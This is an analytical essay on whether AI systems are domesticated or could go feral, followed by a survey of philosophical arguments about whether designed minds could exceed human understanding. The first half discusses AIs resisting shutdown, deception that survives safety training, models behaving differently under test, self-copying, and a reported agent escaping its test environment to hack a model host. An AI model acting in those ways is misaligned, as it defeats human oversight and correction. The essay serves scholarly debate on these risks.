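The main reassurance in Boudry and Friederich's reply comes from their account of domestication. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Dogs have lived under much stricter control. Breeders did not let dogs that attacked people reproduce, so competition to breed made dogs gentler, which shows that even intense competition need not favor aggression.

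Boudry and Friederich apply this to the market for AI. Companies want to sell their systems, customers want systems that do as they are told, and regulators punish harm. All three favour obedient and helpful AIs, so even ruthless competition between companies need not favour selfish ones. The paper compares AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies. An airline whose planes crash will lose passengers, so it has a commercial reason to be safe. The comparison is less reassuring when the harm is hard to see or falls on someone other than the customer. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a company could profit for years by selling businesses an AI sales agent that quietly misleads their customers.

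Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive. Such AIs would resist reprogramming and shutdown for the same reason that animals resist being killed. A reader of one of Boudry's essays pointed out that feral dogs differ from wolves because they keep many of the traits for which people bred their ancestors. An escaped AI would likewise start with the traits its makers had trained into it, and how long those traits lasted would depend on whether they helped it to spread.

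### The exchange of 2026

*Evolvable AI* included several objections to Boudry and Friederich. Boudry quoted these objections at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and answered them one by one. He then condensed his answers into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, and the three researchers replied in July.

They had objected that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Anyone can download, modify and share an open-weights model, one whose trained parameters are public. Because thousands of users, hobbyists and competitors choose what to keep, the three thought the process looked more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replied that domestication normally involves many breeders. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped crops without a central plan, and nobody would say those crops were evolving in the wild. He added that breeders with different tastes produce different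 breeds, so having many selectors should make it less likely that all AIs converge on one selfish type.

Boudry is right that many human choices do not add up to blind selection. But variety among those choices is little comfort if one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster. A few dog breeders could produce dangerous dogs even if most were responsible, and a dangerous AI, unlike a dog, could copy itself onto a million computers. Different developers may also favour the same trait without meaning to. A model that is cheap to run and easy to copy will spread even among people who otherwise want different things.

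The second objection was that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour whatever keeps users engaged, attackers may favour skill at hacking, and spammers may favour messages that get past filters. Boudry accepted that this happens and can do harm, but said that people are still doing the selecting. Tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, and he blamed the companies' pursuit of profit, not the cigarettes. Similarly, he argued that it is simpler to say that people breed poodles because they like fluffy dogs than to say that poodle genes manipulate the human love of fluffy animals.

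The domestication reply works well for cigarettes and poodles, whose makers know roughly what they are selecting for, but spam is a harder case. If a spammer sends out a thousand variants and reuses the ones that get through, the spammer wants them to succeed but may have no idea why they do, and the people who run the filter want them to fail. A human set the goal, but nobody chose the traits that emerge, and those traits work against human defences. Human intentions and blind selection can therefore both shape the same process.

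Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's strongest objection is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, the trait that allows humans to control other species. Farmers breed cows for milk and maize for large cobs, and neither trait helps the cow or the maize to escape. Success at breeding AI could therefore weaken the breeder. Boudry answered that greater ability does not bring with it a desire for self-preservation or dominance, which in his view comes either from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Programmers have been selecting chess computers for better play for decades, and the programs now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to switch off than they used to be.

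The chess example shows that great skill can exist without any urge to dominate. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent that writes software and operates other computers could use those skills to evade control. A third reason a system might come to protect itself is that staying switched on, like having more resources, helps with almost any goal. Boudry and Friederich set this argument aside in their paper as a separate issue, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry calls its assumptions contested. If the argument is sound, AIs could become hard to control without any history of blind selection, and domestication would offer less protection than he thinks.

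### Deception and the limits of testing

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry write that today's language models are already skilled at deceiving people, and that hidden triggers for bad behaviour can survive ordinary safety training. Boudry regards most such behaviour as storytelling. Language models learn from human text, so a model given a scenario about a rogue AI will produce what a rogue AI would plausibly say, just as a model given a romance will produce declarations of love. He adds that companies retrain deceptive models, so deception lowers a model's chances of leaving successors.

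That is true only of deception that the companies notice. Retraining removes clumsy deception and leaves any that testers have missed, much as an imperfect antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. Whether this makes deception more or less common depends on how good the tests are, which is an empirical question.

Boudry later took the argument further in *What Does AI Want?* In biology, he writes, deception serves an interest. A moth with false eyes on its wings understands nothing, but genes for better false eyes leave more copies. A deployed language model has no such interest, he argues, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. That claim is too strong, because users' ratings often help shape the next model. Answers that flatter users can therefore become more common even when they mislead, though this isn't a plot against humanity. Boudry himself mentioned in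 his earlier essay that the pressure to please people has made AIs sycophantic.

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that people will have to judge complex AIs "phenotypically", by how they behave rather than how they work inside. Tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that its true failure rate is no higher than 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. A system that behaved differently when it recognised a test could fail much more often.

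Boudry accepted that AI breeders probably cannot see inside their systems, but noted that dog breeders managed well enough for thousands of years without knowing anything about genetics. The difference is again how much harm a mistake can do. A dog breeder who misjudges an animal finds out when it bites someone, and can then stop breeding from it. That method is acceptable only if people can survive and correct the first serious failure.

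### How close the danger is

Much of the rejoinder is about timing. Boudry's letter had called the three researchers' assessment of how near the danger is "overstated". They replied that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and that some have hacked into other machines and copied themselves there. The April paper had said that known agents were not capable of full self-replication. The two statements may be compatible, since making a copy in an experiment is much easier than sustaining a population that people want to remove. Müller and colleagues grant that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but they regard it as the ability that would let evolution begin.

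Readers of Boudry's second essay raised a more dramatic case, in which an agent system running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This fits poorly with his picture of systems that "just sit there impassively" until someone asks them something. But a single escape produces no lineage, so it does not show that AIs are evolving. The incident suggests that AIs could escape human control through competence alone, before selection becomes important.

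Boudry thinks some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, but he does not expect this to end the world. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good and well-behaved AIs help to hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Both comparisons have weaknesses. By his and Friederich's own account, most computer viruses do not mutate, so decades of living with them reveal little about programs that evolve. A parasite that kills every host dies too, whereas a competitor for the same resources may do well after its rival has gone. Boudry himself notes that humans drove many large animals to extinction, though he attributes this to a contest between one clever species and several dull ones. Feral AIs would resemble parasites for as long as they needed people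 to run power stations and replace broken chips.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to precaution. They quote the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, and cites opposition to nuclear power, which kept people burning coal and other fuels whose smoke killed tens of thousands. The Rio wording partly answers this objection, since it covers only cost-effective measures. But Müller and colleagues go further than Rio, writing that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Under that rule, the most pessimistic expert's forecast would determine policy, however unlikely the outcome.

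The title of their reply warns against leaving the threat to intuition, but they also cite the "converging 'intuition'" they share with Hendrycks as grounds for alarm. They had read Hendrycks and built on his work, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently. Boudry agrees with them on the most urgent measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

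### Humans and AIs as one evolving unit

Everyone in this exchange treats humans and AIs as separate populations, one of which breeds the other or loses control of it. Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, considers whether the two could become parts of a single evolving individual. Many earlier transitions to new kinds of individual joined lineages that had been independent, as when ancient microbes merged to form the complex cell. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey asks whether a new individual could also form around something a lineage has itself produced. AI would be a candidate, since humans made it.

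Things that arise inside a lineage usually remain part of it or depend on it, as duplicated genes and human tools do, but occasionally they escape. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish pass from one animal to another, and their cells have been evolving as separate populations for many generations. This is the closest biological parallel to an AI that goes feral. But experiments with microbes have shown that a lineage that begins as a kind of cheat, exploiting a group, can become a part of the group that helps it reproduce.

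In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) describes three routes that AI might take. Powerful systems that never reproduce could change the conditions in which humans evolve. AIs that do reproduce could form partnerships with humans, as the ancestors of complex cells did with each other. Or AI could become part of what children inherit, which could be as simple as copying the algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's at birth. If one family's AI gave unusually good medical advice, more of the family's children would survive to have children of their own, each of whom would receive a copy of the AI. Natural selection would then favour the human and the AI as a pair, and neither would spread without the other.

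This is a third possibility besides obedient machines and feral ones, and it may be hard to notice because AI would look like a tool for most of the process. It would also be slow, since a generation takes about 25 years if the human-AI pair reproduces only when the human does. The machines could change many times in that period, and people may then replace AIs too quickly for any child to inherit much from its parents' devices.

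### Which disagreements are about facts

Shweta Rana and Harpreet Singh, two medical researchers in New Delhi, suggested a way to make the dispute more concrete. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026), a letter to PNAS, they propose that regulators ask whether a system can "become a lineage" and check for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances of itself without human help.
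- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something produces variation, such as fine-tuning, merging models or rewriting code.
- Some versions do better than others, whether on benchmarks, in the market or at evading removal.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers, robots or an organisation's procedures.

An inspector could check each of these without deciding what to call the result. Many AI agents already have some form of the last four. Boudry and his critics disagree on several factual questions where evidence could change minds. The most divisive is whether any agents can keep copying themselves outside a laboratory without human help. The others are whether buyers reward honesty or only the appearance of it, how much deception testers miss, and whether defenders could contain a population that adapts to them.

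Both sides of the argument over open-weights models agree that thousands of people download, alter and share them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this ecology, Boudry calls it breeding with many breeders, and observing more downloads would not show which name is correct. Hendrycks and Rainey disagree in a similar way about GPT models. As Boudry and Friederich present his account, Hendrycks treats GPT-2 and GPT-3 as successive generations of a lineage. Rainey says current language models persist and improve "without descent", which he calls non-Darwinian change. They agree about what the company did but disagree about whether retraining a model counts as reproduction.

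People may expect AI to be dangerous if they hear that it is undergoing natural selection, or docile if they hear that it is domesticated, but neither conclusion follows from the term alone. Rees and Livio's claim that posthuman evolution "will not involve natural selection" also depends on the definition. It is hard to defend under Lewontin's broad conditions. But if natural selection means only the blind kind, Boudry and Friederich partly agree with Rees, and suggest that its era as the main creative force on Earth may be ending. That forecast would fail if AIs began to reproduce on their own and nobody could stop them.

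## The case that designed minds will exceed human comprehension

People might fail to understand future minds whether designers or competition shaped them. The philosopher Colin McGinn defined the idea of cognitive closure in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* A mind is cognitively closed to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the property of being an electron. Closure differs from ignorance because teaching can't overcome it. A physicist in 1850 had never heard of relativity but could have learned it from a modern textbook.

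Something can be real and natural even if a mind is closed to it, just as ultraviolet light is real though people can't see it. The mind may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas all copy things it has perceived, as David Hume thought human ideas do. Such a mind could watch water freeze and wonder why, but it could never form the idea of atoms, because it can't perceive them.

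McGinn calls a problem absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it, and relatively closed if some kinds of mind could and others couldn't. Arithmetic, for example, is open to humans but closed to armadillos. Designed minds would exceed us in this sense only if they could solve a problem that is closed to humans. McGinn's own example, how the brain produces consciousness, may not qualify. He argues that people will never learn the answer. Introspection reveals experiences but not their link to the brain, while observation of the brain reveals only things arranged in space, and we will never need to refer to experience to explain those observations. He adds that our descendants could grow enormous frontal lobes and still be unable to solve the problem, so long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. If he is right, a designed mind would need a new way of forming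 concepts, not just greater intelligence, to get further.

### The comparison with animals

Rees has compared humans with other animals for about twenty years. In Astrobiology Magazine's *Expectations For A Final Theory?* (2005), he said it would be surprising if human minds were fit to understand every key level of reality, since chimpanzees' minds are not. In Confluence's *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits*, an essay first published by Aeon, he wrote of concepts that humans may be no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism. More recently he told Keen On America, a podcast, that a monkey can't understand quantum mechanics. His argument has four steps:

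1. Other animals cannot grasp most of what humans know, and have no idea that they are missing it.
2. Human brains evolved for life on the African savannah, and their basic architecture has barely changed since.
3. Nothing therefore guarantees that humans can grasp everything important about reality.
4. Organic posthumans or intelligent machines may be able to get further.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, partly because the third is such a modest claim. Rees adds to it only what he calls a "hunch" that there is a limit. But he recognises that the second step also provides evidence for the opposite view. Brains that evolved to cope with the savannah have worked out quantum mechanics and the history of the cosmos, so a mind's origins are a poor guide to how much it can understand.

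In an excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute (2022), the physicist David Wolpert suspects that his dog cannot imagine that its metal food can is made from processed rocks, or that machines made from similar rocks leave the white lines in the sky. He is troubled that the dog has no way to find out that these ideas exist, and he wonders which ideas humans are missing in the same way.

Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, also puts the comparison in statistical form. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none could fully understand physical reality. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of a success after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). After a billion failed species, that is about one in a billion for humans. Wolpert admits that the calculation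 is crude, and it has a serious flaw in assuming that humans are no more likely to succeed than any other species. Just before people invented mathematics, the same calculation would have given similar odds against any species ever proving a theorem.

In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), a review of a book by McGinn, the philosopher Daniel Dennett accepted that some things might forever defy human understanding, but he found the comparison with monkeys unconvincing. A monkey can't understand the questions about electrons, let alone the answers, and it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". Humans, he argued, understand the open questions about consciousness quite well. He asked for an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely could never understand the answer. He added that an unaided human brain probably can't manage long division. People do it with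 tools such as pencil and paper and language, which he considered the greatest such tool.

Rees partly concedes this. Gizmodo quotes an essay in which he calls self-awareness and language "a qualitative leap" that made humans more than just another primate. If so, humans differ from monkeys in the very respect that the comparison depends on. In the summary of an Oxford lecture, Rees suggests that there may be concepts that human brains "(even computer-aided)" can't grasp. This claim is stronger because it allows for tools. The comparison with monkeys does little to support it, since monkeys have neither computers nor a language in which to describe what puzzles them.

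The comparison with animals still has some force for questions that nobody has thought to ask. A person who lacked the concepts to pose a question would be as untroubled by it as the monkey is. But nobody can give an example, since naming the question would show that we could ask it. Animals are therefore evidence that some minds are subject to cognitive closure, but not that ours are.

Rees also gives an example of something people can compute without comprehending. He uses it against the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that any process is computable in principle. To draw the Mandelbrot set, a computer takes a number *c*, starts from zero, and repeatedly squares the result and adds *c*. If *c* is −1, the results alternate between −1 and 0 forever, so −1 belongs to the set. If *c* is 1, they run 1, 2, 5, 26 and keep growing, so 1 does not. Each *c* has two coordinates, and repeating the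 test for every point on the plane produces an endlessly detailed pattern. Rees observes that no human given only the rule could visualise this pattern as they visualise a square. That is true, but mathematicians have proved a good deal about the set, including that it is all in one piece, so being unable to picture something is a milder limit than being unable to understand it.

Rees expects very complex systems, such as the human brain, to be the first things we fail to understand. He suggests that neither brains nor electronic machines may ever know everything about themselves. If he is right, an outsider might understand parts of a designed mind better than the mind itself did.

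### Wolpert's twelve questions

Dennett replies that language and other tools can carry humans past the limits of their brains. Wolpert mainly argues that language and mathematics have limits too, because of the brains that made them. He begins by noting that brains burn more energy for their weight than almost any other organ, and that high intelligence has been very rare in the history of life. He infers that evolution gave humans little more intelligence than they needed to survive as hunters and gatherers. He then asks twelve questions, each leading to the next.

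Wolpert's first four questions are about why humans have science at all. The first is why the abilities of an Einstein are so far beyond anything our ancestors needed. The second is why only one species developed science and mathematics, when brains use so much energy. The third is whether another species could have built something equivalent that humans are too limited to notice. Wolpert thinks not, because no other species has remade the planet, though his fourth question raises the possibility that whales might have the ability but lack the hands. He suggests that feedback answers the first question: people invented tools such as writing that extended their minds, then used their extended minds to invent better ones. But he suspects that this process has only enlarged the abilities humans already had.

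His fifth question is therefore whether people could ever acquire wholly new kinds of mental ability. His sixth uses computer science to ask whether, if humans were a simulation in an alien computer, the aliens could answer questions that humans could not. Wolpert answers yes under several definitions of "simulation". Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A machine with an "oracle" that supplied those answers would be more powerful, but it could not decide the same question about machines with oracles. A stronger oracle could, and so on without end, so any mind in this hierarchy has possible minds above it. Ordinary computers are at the bottom, though, so the hierarchy gives no reason to rank AI above people. Wolpert later sets such results aside because people can at least describe what they cannot compute.

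Wolpert's central argument is in questions seven to nine. He says that the form of human mathematics is severely restricted. The statement "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five symbols, and every proof is a finite sequence of such strings. He considers this form an accident of human history, because human conversation has the same form and language developed for purposes such as boasting. He then asks whether it is just luck that this form can express all of reality, or whether people are unable to conceive of whatever it can't express. An ant that could state the laws of nature only as scent trails might also think it was lucky that scent trails could express all of reality.

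Wolpert's tenth question, the deepest, is whether understanding reality requires ideas that are as basic as that of a question but that humans cannot imagine. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot conceive of a question, let alone an answer. This version avoids Dennett's objection, since people who lacked such an idea would not feel baffled. In the eleventh question, Wolpert tries to suggest an example by asking what mathematics would be like if proofs could be infinitely long, continuous like a curve, or partly random. In the twelfth, he asks whether people could ever find out how much is beyond their understanding.

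Wolpert sees several ways to make progress on the last question, including brain implants and conversations with whales or extraterrestrials. The most relevant here is building a mind that can understand what its makers cannot. A designed successor, whether organic or artificial, might escape the evolutionary accidents that still constrain humans. Wolpert expects such successors within 50 to 100 years and presumes that humans will go extinct soon afterwards. He suggests that before we do, we can "simply ask our question of them."

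Evolution produced minds without conceiving of any of their abilities. Sutton's meta-design could in principle produce minds with abilities that their makers can't conceive of, because the makers supply only a way to learn. If these successors told us that there are things humans cannot conceive of, we would understand the answer but have to take it on trust, because we could not follow the evidence.

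The argument is weakest where it infers a limit on what mathematics can cover from the form mathematics takes. A finite string can describe something infinite. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, takes a few lines. Wolpert replies that such strings only "point at" infinite structures, which our minds can't encompass. But we often understand things without having anything like them in our heads, as astronomers understand the core of the Sun.

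Applying the argument to AI raises a further problem, because a digital computer's programs and data are also finite strings, made from just two symbols. If finite strings leave out most of reality, a mind that runs on such a computer has the same limitation as we do. Wolpert mentions computers that would exceed Turing's limits, but nobody has built one.

He also argues that people will soon be unable to predict, even in theory, what happens when AIs trade through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically. He compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when simple trading programs wiped about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes. This claim again rests on Turing's theory, which rules out a single method for predicting every possible contract, for AIs as well as for people. Many individual contracts may still be easy to follow.

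Wolpert admits that his essay is also a finite string of symbols, so by its own reasoning it may be incomplete, and something he can't conceive of might invalidate it. He compares this to mathematics, where mathematicians still trust their theorems even though Kurt Gödel showed that no sufficiently powerful system can prove its own consistency. The mere possibility of a mistake neither refutes Wolpert's argument nor supports it, and he doesn't say how much of reality is beyond human reach.

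### Minds too large to follow

A designed mind might instead surpass people by being larger and faster, if computers escape the metabolic limits that Rees sees in organic brains. Wolpert notes that human working memory can hold only about seven items at once, a limit that even the simplest computer exceeds. If a theory made sense only to someone who could keep ten thousand facts in mind at once, a machine could use it but no human could.

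People rarely hold a difficult idea in mind all at once. Few can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but anyone who knows the method can do it on paper. Groups can manage far more. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, 1998), a collection of emails, Damien Sullivan remarks that reportedly no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. But engineers understand each part of a 747 and how it connects with the others, so nothing in the aircraft is beyond human comprehension, even though the whole is too large for one mind.

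The same could be true of a machine's ideas. If a machine wrote an argument ten million pages long, one person reading 240 pages a day would need about 114 years to read it. A hundred people could divide it up and finish in about fourteen months, though they would then have to explain their parts to one another. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer imagine an alien species that arrives already knowing everything scientists hope to discover. They think we might learn what it knows in stages, and that this "might take generations". Even so, the knowledge would not be closed to us in McGinn's sense.

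In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and thought that "strong superhumanity" would involve a deeper change than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. The example suggests that it would not. But by the same reasoning, a human mind run at high speed would have human thoughts, only sooner, and other humans could follow them if they had the time. An argument from scale to ideas that nobody could grasp therefore also needs a difference in kind, which brings it back to the comparison with animals.

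The argument from scale would be stronger if some ideas could not be broken into parts because each part made sense only in light of all the others. Such ideas may exist, but nobody has shown that they do. Whether an idea is closed to human minds is also a separate question from how large it is. McGinn, for example, thinks that humans cannot conceive of what a bat experiences when it navigates by echoes, and he stresses that the experience is simple.

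In practice, a delay in understanding may matter almost as much as an absolute limit on it. If machines discovered in a year what people needed ten years to learn, after a century people would be 900 years behind. They could choose what to study, as scientists do now, and catch up on the few subjects they cared about most. But they could no longer keep track of everything the machines had discovered, and a machine could act on an idea long before any person understood it.

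### Minds with different origins

People often work out what others want by assuming that others are like themselves. Everyone gets hungry and avoids pain, so even a stranger's behaviour usually makes some sense. A designed mind would not have evolved with us and might not feel hunger or pain, so people might be unable to work out its aims. Rees, in *What are the limits of human understanding*, makes a similar point about aliens, whose brains might structure consciousness in ways people can't conceive. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, extended the comparison to machines in October 2026, saying "Now we're creating alien beings" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

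Vinge's essay contains a more radical version of the argument. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, and to grow or shrink to suit the problem. If one of them split into a thousand copies in the morning and merged again at night, it would be hard to say what any one copy wanted for itself, or whether it would regard the merger as a death. The human idea of an aim applies to a creature with one body and one continuous life, and it might not apply to such a mind.

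Still, a mind's aims can be clear even if its origins differ from ours. A chess program has no evolutionary past, yet anyone can tell that it plays to win. Today's language models are also not entirely alien, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. The argument is more convincing for a system that acquires its aims through some other kind of training, since its makers would neither have chosen those aims nor have inherited similar ones. Even then, an unfamiliar aim might be harmless. Vinge thought that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

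Vinge is best known for claiming that humans cannot predict what will happen after greater-than-human intelligence arrives. He called its arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded", and said that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". He argued that foresight already lets humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can, and that machines with much faster foresight would leave humans as far behind as humans have left the animals. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

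He treated the wall as only partly opaque. In the same essay, he predicted that the minds beyond it would communicate at very high bandwidth, and that much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost. In the 1998 emails, he claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable", and he admitted that he liked to speculate about what would follow. Later writers narrowed the claim further under the name Vingean uncertainty, which means being able to predict that a more capable agent will succeed but not how.

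In the same exchange, the programmer Hal Finney questioned the popular comparison between humans trying to understand posthumans and insects trying to understand humans. Insects don't understand people, but their instincts amount to a rough model of the world that works for some human behaviour. Butterflies flee from large animals and so escape some of the people who try to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have long lived off humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, without coming close to following their thoughts.

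This is a good answer to the claim that nothing could be predicted, but it is only partly reassuring. Butterflies became cautious because countless less cautious ones died, and humanity might not get so many attempts. Their caution also protects them only from the kinds of danger their ancestors met, so a butterfly can dodge a net but can't anticipate that a farmer will plough up the meadow.

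## The case that human understanding has no fixed ceiling

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks Rees is wrong about the limits of human minds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he quotes Rees's suggestion that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's, and replies that this "cannot be so". He holds that people can explain anything that has an explanation, and that another mind could be faster than ours or have more memory but could not differ from ours in kind.

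### Deutsch's argument from universal computers

Deutsch starts with the fact that some simple sets of operations are universal. A machine that can perform them can do any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A single operation, NAND, is enough for all of logic. It takes two inputs and gives "false" only if both are true. If both inputs are the same, NAND works as NOT, and NAND followed by NOT works as AND. Engineers can combine such operations with memory to make a computer that runs any program. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch points out that even the chip in his washing machine is a universal computer. Manufacturers built circuits that could only run washing machines until general-purpose chips became cheaper.

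Deutsch (2019) then argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that brains are universal too. He writes that all thinking is a form of computation, so human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can, "subject only to limitations of speed or memory capacity". Technology can remove those limitations, because people could speed up their own thinking with whatever makes a machine think faster.

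Some concepts might still require a component that a designed mind has and humans lack. Deutsch answers this objection in *David Deutsch*, an interview with Patel, by imagining someone born without the part of the brain that makes love possible. That part would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the right signals could replace it. If humans lacked a component for some kind of insight, they could add it in the same way.

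His last premise is that people are "universal explainers", able to create an explanation for anything that can be explained. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks that all new knowledge comes from guessing and then criticising the guesses, and that any thinking machine would have to work the same way. He adds that a world only superhumans could explain would be as arbitrary as a supernatural one, and that we might as well have kept the Greek myth that explained winter by Persephone's yearly stay in the underworld.

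The comparison with the supernatural is the weakest part of the argument. McGinn's closed problems have natural answers that humans can't reach. People gave up the Persephone myth because the tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons better, and someone who suspects humans can't explain everything can still prefer the better explanation. Deutsch's point works better as advice, since people who assume a problem is beyond them will probably stop working on it.

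### From computing to explaining

Most of the dispute is about whether universal computation implies universal explanation. The chip in a washing machine is a universal computer, but it doesn't explain anything. Deutsch accepts this, and told Pinker that a universal machine comes with almost no knowledge built in and that the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to program it. Universality implies that a suitable program exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it.

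Deutsch's view of apes makes the gap clearer. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human intellect if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. On his account, an ape has nearly all the hardware it needs to understand quantum mechanics but can't because it has the wrong program. Humans could be in the same position relative to a designed mind. Deutsch denies this because he thinks our program is universal, but he has not proved it. In *Deutsch Files III*, he says that his proof concerns computation in physics, and that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it.

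Critics also reply that people can carry out a computation without understanding it. Suppose someone does one step of arithmetic a second. In a billion years, she could complete about 3 × 10¹⁶ steps, which a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in about half a minute. She could check every step and still not understand why the final answer is right. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point by imagining a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing any Chinese.

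Deutsch can answer that he never equated understanding with following instructions. If understanding is itself a program, a person with enough extra hardware could run it as part of her own thinking and so understand what the other mind understands. But she might have changed so much that her old friends could no longer understand her. Rees expects that organic posthumans may understand things we cannot, while Deutsch would call the same beings people who had learned more. Their disagreement is therefore partly about who counts as human. Deutsch's argument offers little reassurance to anyone who wants to understand future minds without becoming much more like them.

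Patel also cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, except for people with serious brain defects. He attributed other people's failures to learn to culture and motivation, and mentioned relatives who, once forced to emigrate, quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. Patel replied that identical twins raised apart have similar IQ scores, which suggests that biology matters too. If Deutsch can attribute every failure to culture or motivation, it is hard to see what evidence could count against his view. Whether every individual can learn matters less for humanity as a whole, because a few people who understand a discovery can teach others and put it to use.

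### Having a theory and being able to picture it

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) make a more cautious case. They argue that pessimists conflate several kinds of limit, and they distinguish representational access (the ability to form an accurate theory of something) from imaginative understanding (an immediate, intuitive grasp of that theory).

One of their examples is the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Nobody can picture one, but its corners and edges are easy to count. A cube is two squares with their matching corners joined, and a tesseract is two cubes joined the same way. Each cube has 8 corners, so a tesseract has 16. The two cubes have 24 edges between them, and joining their corners adds 8 more, which makes 32. Anyone who follows this has representational access to part of four-dimensional geometry without being able to imagine it.

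Vlerick and Boudry (2017) had already used this distinction against McGinn in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. Much of his evidence about consciousness is that people feel confused when they think about it. Boudry and colleagues ask whether he would also say that humans are closed to quantum mechanics. If he would, closure is compatible with having an extremely accurate theory. If he wouldn't, confusion is poor evidence of closure, since quantum mechanics confuses people too. McGinn also argues, without relying on confusion, that humans understand things by breaking them into parts that interact according to laws, and that consciousness cannot be explained this way. Boudry and colleagues call this speculation with little connection to current cognitive science.

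They also distinguish bare brains from scaffolded ones, which have help from things outside them, including writing, mathematics, computers and other people. No climate scientist could work out the weather of a warmer planet in her head, but a computer can do the arithmetic for her. The physicists who discovered the Higgs boson particle in 2012 probably understand the discovery only as a group, in the same way that engineers understand a Boeing 747. A limit on what one unaided brain can do is therefore weak evidence about the limits of science.

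Limits on understanding can be hard, where progress stops completely, or soft, where each step takes more effort than the last but none is impossible. Boudry and his colleagues think science is more likely to meet a soft limit. Suppose each discovery takes 10% more work than the one before. The hundredth would then take about 12,500 times as much work as the first, and a civilisation that did the same amount of work each year would slow almost to a halt without ever meeting a question it couldn't answer in principle. A machine that could put a thousand times as much work into each problem would get only about 72 discoveries further. With a soft limit like this one, designed minds would be ahead of us, but not so far ahead that we couldn't understand them.

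### How physicists use quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is the best example of a theory that people can use precisely even though they cannot picture what it describes. It assigns each possible route of a particle a number called an amplitude, which can be negative or complex. To find the probability of a result, physicists add the amplitudes of all the routes that lead to it and square the size of the total.

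Suppose a half-silvered mirror gives a photon, a particle of light, two possible paths. A second half-silvered mirror brings the paths back together in front of two detectors, A and B. The photon can reach each detector by two routes, each with an amplitude of size ½. A physicist can adjust the paths so that the amplitudes have the same sign at A and opposite signs at B. The probability is then (½ + ½)² = 1 at A and (½ − ½)² = 0 at B, so all the photons arrive at A. If photons behaved like tiny balls, each route would contribute a probability of ¼, and each detector would receive half the photons.

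If the physicist blocks one path, only one route to each detector remains, with a probability of (½)² = ¼. A quarter of the photons therefore reach B, where none arrived before. No one can picture a ball that reaches a town only when someone closes one of the roads to it, but the calculation takes two lines and experiments confirm it.

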